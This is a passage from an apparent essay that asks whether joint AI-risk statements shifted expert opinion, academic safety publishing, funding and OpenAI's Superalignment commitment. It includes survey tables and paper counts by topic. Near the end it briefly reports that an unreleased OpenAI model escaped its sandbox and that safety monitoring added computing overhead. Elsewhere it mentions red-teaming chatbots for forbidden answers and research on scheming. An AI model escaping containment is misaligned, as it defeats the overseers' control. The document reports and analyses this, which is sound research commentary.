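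If ignorance were the main cause, reading a good argument should help. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the data were not enough to establish that any text had an effect. This gives some reason to doubt that a short public statement would persuade sceptical researchers, though only 87 people reached the questions after the reading.

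Experts who already work on safety disagree too. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions. The interviewees also disagreed about what the field had done wrong, and one complaint was that it had called for an unhelpful pause.

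### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited them in four ways:

- invitations to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals
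- nominations by people who had already taken part
- a public form on which experts could nominate themselves
- approaches through professional networks.

Through the first two routes, 826 people received an invitation and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The response rate outside these routes is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the form or heard about the study through a network.

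The participants gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons others had given, and could revise their own. In all, 214 people finished the three rounds. They considered 24 risks, but rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. These were the five with the highest average severity:

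| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing more is done | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

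The order of the five means very little, since their scores differ by only 0.05. "Catastrophe" covers much more than extinction, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to democracy. Comparing the 21.5% with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey therefore doesn't show that experts have become four times as worried.

Comparing the list with the Singapore Consensus shows that an agenda can have wide support and still cover only part of what worries the experts. The Singapore Consensus also gives a lot of space to dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. But it leaves out policy research, and competition and the concentration of power are largely political and economic problems.

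The experts agreed much more about responsibility than about priorities. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus only when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. For most risks, the experts reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility for dealing with them. They also mostly agreed that users and the general public are the most vulnerable.

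Experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, where there is no historical record to consult. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. They also disagreed about who has a moderate share of responsibility, such as the companies that supply computing power. More data might settle the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is, but the one over responsibility is partly about values.

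Joint drafting could not have produced these results. A co-author who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely has to persuade the others, accept a softer sentence or leave, whereas a Delphi participant with the same view can enter a low number that stays in the data. Junior researchers can also contradict famous ones anonymously. Readers get a distribution of views instead of the phrase "some experts", which the *International AI Safety Report* often has to use. Seeing the group's answers could still tempt participants to move towards the middle, but they also saw the reasons for those answers, which are a better basis for changing an estimate than popularity.

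The method can't correct for who takes part. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI safety organisation or a university post with a focus on AI risk, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria excluded most people who had judged the subject unimportant and worked on something else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be unusually worried, and that people rated the risks in their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest. Of the participants, 79% were from Europe or North America and 68% were men.

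The panel also overlaps slightly with the drafters. At least ten of the people named in the study contributed to at least one of the Singapore editions, including Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write both, and Brian Tse, who joined the 2026 committee. None of the 25 *Science* authors is among the named participants. So concern about dangerous capabilities and weapons extends well beyond the people who wrote the documents, at least among those who study AI risk for a living.

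### Polls that reused the Statement's sentence

Pollsters have also put the exact words of the 2023 Statement to people who had never been asked to sign it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did so at a Harvard book talk and compared their results with two earlier polls:

| Group | Date | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
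| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at the talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same people afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The newest figures are the least informative about wider opinion. They come from surveys of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the people who chose to attend were hardly typical. Only 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, so the 83 or so who agreed before the talk were less than half of the audience.

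The gap between voters and undergraduates is harder to explain. The students answered later, when AI was more capable, but were much less likely to agree. Kestin and Soares suggest that the difference from their own audience may partly reflect rising concern as AI advanced, but two polls of such different groups can't establish a trend. They do show that agreement with the same 22-word statement can range from a minority to a large majority, depending on who answers.

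None of these groups consisted of AI researchers. The closest comparison is a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarise. Only 36% of respondents found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5% of the people the survey targeted took part, and they answered before ChatGPT was released, so the figure may be a poor guide to what these researchers would say now.

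## What academics published before and after 2023

Most AI researchers told AI Impacts in October 2023 that safety research deserved a higher priority. Their publications are better evidence of what they went on to do themselves. In November 2026 Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers accepted since 2020 by ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language and three on ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

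A LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, has a longer series for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone:

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share | Safety papers at three conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not covered | | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
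| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | Not covered | | 999 | 8.3% |

The two series agree closely, but they are not independent. Both come from DeepSeek language models that sorted papers into almost identical classes, so they probably share many mistakes.

### How a language model sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro filtered the papers in two stages. In the first, the model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told the model to put doubtful cases in safety or ethics, because they could remove a paper later but could not recover one they had lost. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second stage, a newer version of the model rated how central safety was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the main goal). They dropped every paper rated 1,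 which left 2,182.

They then ran a model from a different family, Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time about which papers to keep in the first stage, and 85% of the time in the second. Most papers passed the second stage, so the models could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the second stage it was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement: (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46.

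One of the two researchers read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this stage and judged the original model correct on 29. That is reassuring, though checking only disagreements can't catch papers that both models got wrong. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the rise from 34 papers to 1,282 is far too large for such errors to explain.

The definition of safety is a bigger problem. Under Silva and Oduro's rules for the model, an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability research, while an attack on a large language model counts as safety. A professor might have spent 2020 tricking image classifiers into mistaking one object for another, and 2025 tricking chatbots into giving forbidden answers. That professor would be counted as a new safety researcher, even if the methods and motives had stayed the same. Some of the growth must come from cases like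 this, because so many researchers switched to language models.

Silva and Oduro argue about whose suffering counts as a safety problem; they did not set out to test whether joint statements work. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They expected safety researchers to leave out racism, and the results fit. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They concluded that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends more on who is harmed than on how severe the harm is.

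Part of this result follows from the definition, since the rules put most work on social bias in the ethics class. The researchers acknowledged this and added measures that do not depend on the classes. For example, of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The rest include studies that found toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English, although such filters are a safety measure. This is good evidence that the two fields describe harm in different terms, but weaker evidence of why, because separate conferences and funders could also explain the difference.

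### Which papers could a statement have prompted?

The count of 160 safety papers for 2023 is nearly a baseline from before the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023. ICLR closed submissions for its 2023 conference in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and ICML, ACL and NeurIPS closed theirs by the middle of May 2023. Among the larger conferences, only EMNLP, another language conference, had a deadline after the Statement, about three weeks later.

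The papers in the 2024 count had these deadlines:

| Conference | Submission deadline | Months after ChatGPT | Months after the Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| ICLR | 28 September 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| NAACL (language) | 15 December 2023 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| ICML | 1 February 2024 | 14 | 8 |
| ACL | 15 February 2024 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| NeurIPS | 22 May 2024 | 18 | 12 |
| EMNLP | 15 June 2024 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

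If a project takes six months from first idea to submission, the Statement came too late for AAAI and ICLR, which accounted for a third of the 14,513 papers in the 2024 count, but it could have prompted papers at the other conferences. ChatGPT came out early enough for all of them. If the Statement had been the main cause of the jump, safety's share should have risen less in 2024 at ICLR than at NeurIPS, whose deadline was almost eight months later. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the shares at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as similar, which gives no sign of a delay at ICLR, although the description covers the whole period and not 2024 alone.

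The later documents do worse on this test. *Science* published its paper on extreme risks only two days before the NeurIPS deadline in May 2024. The preprint had come out the previous October, about three months before ICML's deadline and almost seven before NeurIPS's. By the same six-month rule, the preprint was too late for ICML but could have prompted papers at NeurIPS and EMNLP. The first full International AI Safety Report came out one day before ICML's 2025 deadline, and the Singapore Consensus came out one week before NeurIPS's. Neither can have had much influence on the 1,282 safety papers of 2025. Both were early enough for the 2026 conferences, where safety's share rose to about 1.4 times its 2025 level, but that was a smaller increase than between 2023 and 2024, when the share nearly tripled before either document existed.

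So, based on the timing, the Statement could have caused the steepest growth, and the *Science* preprint could have caused the part of that growth at NeurIPS and EMNLP. Other possible causes are ChatGPT, the language models that universities could download from 2023, and any new grants.

### Language models as a rival explanation

Research on language models grew rapidly across machine learning in these years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers at five leading conferences that had "language model" among their automatically extracted keywords. They found fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. This work gives safety researchers more to study, so its growth alone might explain an increase in safety papers.

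A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers in 2023. There are three figures to compare for 2025:

- If safety papers had only kept pace with the total number of papers at the ten conferences, there would have been about 300.
- If they had kept pace with papers on language models, there would have been about 630.
- There were actually 1,282.

By this estimate, the boom in language models explains much of the growth but leaves about 650 papers unexplained. That figure is approximate because the two counts cover different sets of conferences, many safety papers are not about language models, and a paper can be about language models without having the phrase among its extracted keywords. The unexplained papers also can't all be credited to joint statements, because chatbots that refuse requests gave researchers a new kind of system to attack, and some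 academics may have followed new grants.

Sudden growth is also fairly normal in machine learning. Khanbayov and Kurban examined 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, and 30 of them at least tripled within three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and video, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, a 16-fold increase. Over the same three years, safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 to 744, also about 16-fold. Diffusion models became popular without an open letter. They worked well, and researchers could build on one another's code.

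Access to language models, however, did not make every neighbouring field boom. Ethics researchers used the new models too, and by Silva and Oduro's approximate count, papers on race and generative AI rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. Yet ethics papers as a whole grew less than fourfold in those five years, while the conferences themselves grew nearly threefold. Something favoured safety in particular. It could have been the warnings about extinction or the commercial importance of chatbots that follow instructions, which made safety methods useful to people with no interest in extinction.

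### Which safety topics grew

If the documents had redirected research, papers should have appeared on the subjects the documents emphasised. The next table compares the two counts with the two lists of research problems in the 2024 *Science* paper. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

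| Main topic | Papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | On the lists in *Science*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 | Yes |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 | Partly, under robustness |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 | Partly, under oversight |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 | Yes |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 | Yes |
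| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 11 | 55 | Yes |
| Control | 2 | 9 | Not as a separate topic |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 | Partly, under resilience |

The first three topics make up 72% of the safety papers at the ten conferences, and a university group can study all three cheaply. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. With such a model, a doctoral student can run a typical interpretability experiment, recording the internal activity as the model processes a sentence, changing part of that activity and seeing how the answer changes. For red-teaming, the student can calculate which extra words in a prompt would make a refusal less likely. For alignment training, the student can adjust the parameters and measure whether the model behaves better.

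The neglected topics are harder to study this way. Researchers can't infer anything about what the most powerful models can do from a small model's failure to help with a biological weapon. Testing the most powerful models requires access to them, specialists in biology and some care about what to publish. Work on scheming requires a model capable enough to pursue a hidden aim. So the distribution of papers is what one would expect if academics mostly chose problems they had the resources to study.

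It also partly matches the first list in the *Science* paper, which included interpretability, robustness and oversight. But interpretability made up more of the field before the documents than after them. According to Silva and Oduro, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the exact computations inside a model, grew most in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers on it in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

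Dangerous-capability evaluation is a better test because it was less familiar at universities. Only eleven of more than 69,000 papers over six years were about it, which is a very weak response. Adding control, scheming and biological risk brings the total to 28. The three-conference series, which includes 2026, is somewhat more encouraging, with 101 papers on these four topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* says that evaluations of dangerous capabilities and work on deception appeared "essentially from zero". Even so, the 101 papers make up only about 4% of the safety papers in that series.

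Both counts probably understate this work. Each paper is counted under one main topic, so a study that uses interpretability to detect deception may count only as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests of models. Companies and government institutes release many of their evaluations as reports rather than papers. The counts could be missing a few hundred papers for these reasons, but they are unlikely to have missed a large move by academics into the subjects most closely related to human extinction.

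Agent foundations, the least practical part of safety research, hardly grew between 2020 and 2025. This theory of idealised rational agents, which Yudkowsky's institute long promoted, accounted for roughly six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 (about 18%) and roughly eight of the 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Academics took up the parts of safety research that resembled their existing work and mostly ignored the theory the field had begun with.

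### Why other counts differ

A broader definition makes the change around 2023 look much smaller. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security in a large English-language collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 such articles were published between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312% over the period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reports 315% growth for 2017 to 2022. Both figures work out to about 33% a year.

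In both editions, safety made up about 2% of AI research, which is in the middle of the *Science* paper's estimated range. Safety in this broad sense was therefore growing quickly before any of the 2023 documents, and roughly as fast as AI research as a whole. ETO found an especially big jump in 2023, but its data stop at the end of that year, too early to show much of what followed the Statement. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found growth since 2016, but their review has the same limitation because they ended their search on 1 November 2023.

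The largest disagreement is about which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27% of those they called safety. Roytburg and Miller had counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, while Silva and Oduro mostly put them in their reliability class. Someone could therefore accurately claim either that academics have always worked on safety, by using the broad definition, or that there was a sudden change after 2023, by using the narrow one.

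The share of papers on safety also depends on which institutions are counted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI research from five companies and six leading American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. It counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 with authors at the universities and 383 with authors at the companies. After adjustment for each institution's share of the authors, these papers made up 12% of the universities' output and 16% of the companies'. These shares are much higher than 6.4% because the study excluded machine learning unrelated to generative AI and included work on bias, privacy and errors.

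The companies had far more influence than their number of papers suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Alignment training became a popular academic subject after companies had shown that it made chatbots more useful, and a doctoral student is more likely to pick up a topic from a heavily cited technical paper than from a public statement. Strauss and colleagues trace the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to ideas about existential risk. They think these ideas later spread to universities, partly through Russell's centre at Berkeley. If they are right, the concern reached academics through colleagues and research centres that existed before 2023.

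### Who works with whom

Co-authorship can also show whether separate groups have come together. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then built a network linking co-authors. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

They also looked at how many people connect the two fields. The shortest chain between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who have never worked together might run through a shared colleague, or through a colleague of a colleague. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these shortest chains. In the abstract, this finding appears as 5% of papers carrying more than 85% of the links, but the results are about authors.

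The finding is also less striking than it looks, because the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few very well-connected people hold most scientific networks together. Better evidence of a real gap is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% after the shuffle.

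*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines what the two fields write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned the other field without really engaging with it, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. A paper counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field, so the label doesn't necessarily mean a refusal to talk. Someone writing about a new way to interpret a model, for example, has little reason to discuss discrimination in hiring.

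Both studies are about the gap between safety and ethics. They do not measure the gap between academic machine learning and the safety community, with its non-profits and private donors. A Stanford professor and a Redwood Research employee would both count as safety authors if they wrote about misaligned models, so the 83.1% could have stayed the same even if the two communities had merged completely after 2023.

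The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closer to measuring that distance. It reports a full-text search of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The post estimates that the search missed about a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would only raise the 2026 figure to about 17%. It concludes that most of the growth is coming from researchers outside the dedicated safety community.

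This is the best publication evidence for the behaviour hypothesis, because it shows that people without visible ties to the old safety field now publish on its subjects. It doesn't show why they do, and many may think of their work as making language models more reliable and not expect it to be counted as research on misalignment.

### What the signers did themselves

If signing a document changes what academics study, the change should be easiest to see in the signers' own publications. Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent case. His first signature, on the 2015 letter, had no obvious effect on his research. For the next seven years he continued to work mainly on making machines learn better. In 2021, for instance, he and his colleagues introduced GFlowNets, a method for generating many promising candidates, such as possible drug molecules, instead of only the best one.

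Bengio has said that he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. He signed the pause letter before the Center for AI Safety published its Statement, and eight days before the Statement he posted an essay on how rogue AI might arise. His change of mind therefore preceded the Statement, but his new research came after it. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on whether one could put an upper limit on the probability that an AI agent's next action would cause harm. In February 2025 he and others proposed what they called Scientist AI, and that June he launched LawZero to build it.

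Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other systems. If an AI agent was about to run a command on a hospital's computers, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm. If the estimate were 3% and the permitted limit 1%, it would block the command. The proposal changes Bengio's research question, but relies on the kind of probabilistic methods he was already developing, including GFlowNets.

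Yoshua Bengio's signatures may still have mattered to his career in safety, since they committed him publicly and probably helped make him an obvious choice to chair the International AI Safety Report. But he signed because he was already concerned. Geoffrey Hinton's case is similar, except that he had stopped doing regular research by the time he signed the Statement, so the change was in his public remarks rather than his publications.

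Other academics who co-wrote the joint documents had worked on safety for years. In 2016, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan co-wrote a paper on how a robot could learn a person's goals by cooperating with them, seven years before they co-wrote the first version of the *Science* paper. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, first became known for a method for modelling continuous change with neural networks. By October 2023 he had co-written a study with Anthropic researchers on why language models flatter their users. This safety research was presumably one reason he was invited to work on the report.

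Dragan did take up a new topic around the time of the *Science* paper. She had worked mainly on how robots interact with people. In March 2024, between the paper's preprint and its publication, she co-authored Google DeepMind's tests of whether its models had dangerous capabilities, a subject the *Science* paper had described as neglected. But she had gone to Google DeepMind to lead its safety work, and the new job explains the new topic better than her signature does. The move also took her expertise at least partly out of the university, so it would count as a loss for academic safety research.

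Some co-authors of the *Science* paper continued to do much the same research as before. Three months after it came out, Jeff Clune and others presented The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. This work is closer to the rapid progress the *Science* co-authors warned about than to the safety research they asked for, although Clune and his colleagues did discuss its dangers. In January 2025 Frank Hutter and his group published a model that makes predictions from small tables of data. This is consistent with Hutter's argument that the field as a whole should do more safety research, which doesn't require every specialist to change subject.

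In none of these cases does signing seem to have caused a change in research, though these are well-known people and not a representative sample. This is expected, because people usually sign a statement after they have become worried. The Center for AI Safety also hoped to affect people who had not signed, so a better test would look at their research. If the Statement worked as intended and also changed research, non-signers' safety research should have grown faster after May 2023 in departments where several professors had signed than in similar departments where none had.

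## Funding, conference tracks and research posts

Most academics signed none of these documents, so if the documents changed what those academics study, they most likely did so through funding. Funders began paying for more safety research in 2023, but several of their programmes were under way before the documents that might seem to have prompted them.

### Grants from governments and foundations

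The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, with up to $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy, for two rounds of grants. Applications for the first round were due by 26 May, four days before the Statement came out. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the Statement, had announced the programme on LessWrong as the result of a year of negotiation, so planning began around early 2022. Of the documents covered here, only the 2015 letter is early enough to have prompted the programme. The letter had helped to put one of the foundation's officials in touch with Stuart Russell, but that was seven years before the planning began.

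In October 2023 the foundation announced its first awards, worth $10.9 million. Several funded work on robots, vehicles and other machines that learn to control their own movements. Engineers had studied the safety of such machines for years, so these grants may have paid for more research without changing its direction.

Britain's spending also began before the Statement. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 the institute announced £8.5 million in grants to outside researchers studying how society can withstand the effects of AI. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, with £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had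 joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and about 60 projects in eight countries had received grants.

The Alignment Project comes closer than any other programme since 2023 to what the behaviour hypothesis predicts. Its organisers wrote research questions for complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists, many of whom had never worked on AI safety. It also has strong personal links to the joint documents. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, along with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, both of whom contributed to *The Singapore Consensus* in 2025. But *The Singapore Consensus* used the British institute's own research agenda as a source, so the ideas may have passed from the funder to the document.

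The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in Britain, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to build AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, had published an outline of the idea in December 2022. Bengio became the programme's scientific director in 2024, which probably made it more attractive to academics.

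Canada is a harder case because its programme came after the Statement. The government announced C$50 million for a safety institute in April 2024 and launched it that November. About C$27 million of this goes through CIFAR, which supports university researchers. Bengio, the country's best-known computer scientist, holds a CIFAR research chair, and Canada had taken part in the Bletchley Park summit. It is hard to separate the effect of the documents from that of the summit or of Bengio himself.

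Singapore's government made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024, a year before the first Singapore Consensus. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million to work on trust in digital technology generally.

Companies also funded some academic work. On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, with help from several philanthropists. Bengio and his colleagues had released the preprint of their *Science* paper only the day before, too late to have prompted the fund.

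### Funders who helped with the drafting

Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for AI safety research in February 2025. More than two dozen researchers, including Bengio and Kolter, received grants of up to $500,000. Michael Belinsky, who ran the programme, went to the meeting in Singapore in April. He and Dalrymple are listed as contributors to *The Singapore Consensus*, as are staff of the British and Singaporean safety institutes.

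Because funders attended the meeting, some people who award grants knew the agenda well and could correct it before it was published. They could have used it afterwards to choose projects, or could have steered it towards projects they already funded. Belinsky and Dalrymple contributed as individuals, were not on the planning committee, and came from organisations whose programmes were already running, so their names are not evidence that either programme followed the document.

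A better test would compare a funder's calls for proposals from before and after May 2025. If a foundation that had funded only attacks on chatbots then asked for work on double-blind audits, using the Singapore Consensus's wording, that would be good evidence of influence, particularly if the applicants had not worked on audits before.

The drafters also called for "accelerated investment in research". Many contributors were researchers who might apply for the money. This is true of research agendas in most sciences and doesn't make the request wrong, but a funder should give it less weight than the same request from people with nothing to gain.

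### Conferences and societies

The scientific society AAAI had a special track on safe and robust AI at its conference in February 2023. Authors had submitted their papers the previous summer, before ChatGPT was released. The organisers widened the track the next year to cover "responsible" AI, and for the 2025 conference they added a track on AI alignment.

The new name is a small sign of legitimacy. Ten years earlier, "alignment" was a term used mainly by people around Eliezer Yudkowsky, and now a mainstream society was asking for papers on it. ICLR made a similar change for 2025, adding "alignment" to the submission subject area that already covered fairness, safety and privacy. The joint documents may have contributed to both changes, but another strong explanation is that alignment training had become a routine step in making chatbots by 2024.

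A conference track can help a subject by giving its papers reviewers who understand them. A young researcher can also plan a career around a topic more safely if a large conference has specifically invited papers on it. But some of the papers would have gone to the main conference anyway, so the number of papers in a track overstates how much research the track created.

The specialist conferences are older than the Statement. Roytburg and Miller included three conferences on safety and ethics in their study: AIES and FAccT, which began in 2018, and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which first met in February 2023.

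A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has much closer ties to the documents. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the summit there, and its second a year later at UNESCO's headquarters. Russell was its first president. Its executive director, Mark Nitzberg of Russell's centre at Berkeley, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper partly to the association's members, whom they placed "at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment". The association might reduce the distance they measured between safety and ethics researchers. Its founders had been in the field for years, though, so the association is better evidence that they could attract an audience than that the documents had recruited them.

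### University posts

Research posts are the hardest to trace. Universities usually advertise for a professor of machine learning and let the person they hire choose the topic, and no comprehensive register lists those who choose safety.

Several of the academic routes into the field opened before 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the joint statements (the 2015 letter and the pause letter), has funded fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in "AI existential safety" since 2021. It had the money for these fellowships only because of a gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. New York University had an alignment research group by 2022, and Carnegie Mellon opened a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems at about the same time.

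Universities also lose safety researchers, and companies can offer them higher salaries and access to the most capable models. Jacob Steinhardt, who became a professor at Berkeley after his 2015 grant, appears among the contributors to *The Singapore Consensus* under Transluce, a non-profit he co-founded. Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor, appears under Google DeepMind. A person can hold two positions, so neither entry proves that a researcher left his university. Still, a count of new academic posts would mean little without a count of the people who left.

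### What became of OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the Statement, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on aligning AI much more intelligent than people, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had also signed the Statement, and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team. The timing is only weak evidence that the Statement influenced the commitment, because OpenAI had employed alignment researchers for years and a company would need more than five weeks to plan such a commitment.

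OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, following the resignations of Sutskever and Leike. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its use "never came close" to 20%. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

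The wording of the promise makes it harder to judge than these figures suggest. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and tripled its capacity every year. If it reserved 20 of the original units for four years, the team's share of the whole would fall quickly:

| Year | Total capacity | Reserved for the team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
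| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

So even a company that kept the promise could have ended up spending less than 1% of its capacity on the work. But in the first year, 1–2% would still be far too little. OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, which undercuts any argument that it had until July 2027 and would provide most of it near the end.

Some money did reach universities. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, supported by Eric Schmidt, for outside researchers working on the team's problems. Academic laboratories could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for fellowships. The grants helped academics but were a much smaller commitment than the one that had made headlines.

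The 20% figure came up again in 2026, this time as the extra computing needed for safety monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) described the computing used by the company's new monitoring. If every task that used to need 100 units of computing now needs 120, monitoring takes up one sixth of the total. That is a substantial share, but it goes to watching AI systems at work, not to the research promised in 2023.

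### Measuring a company against one third

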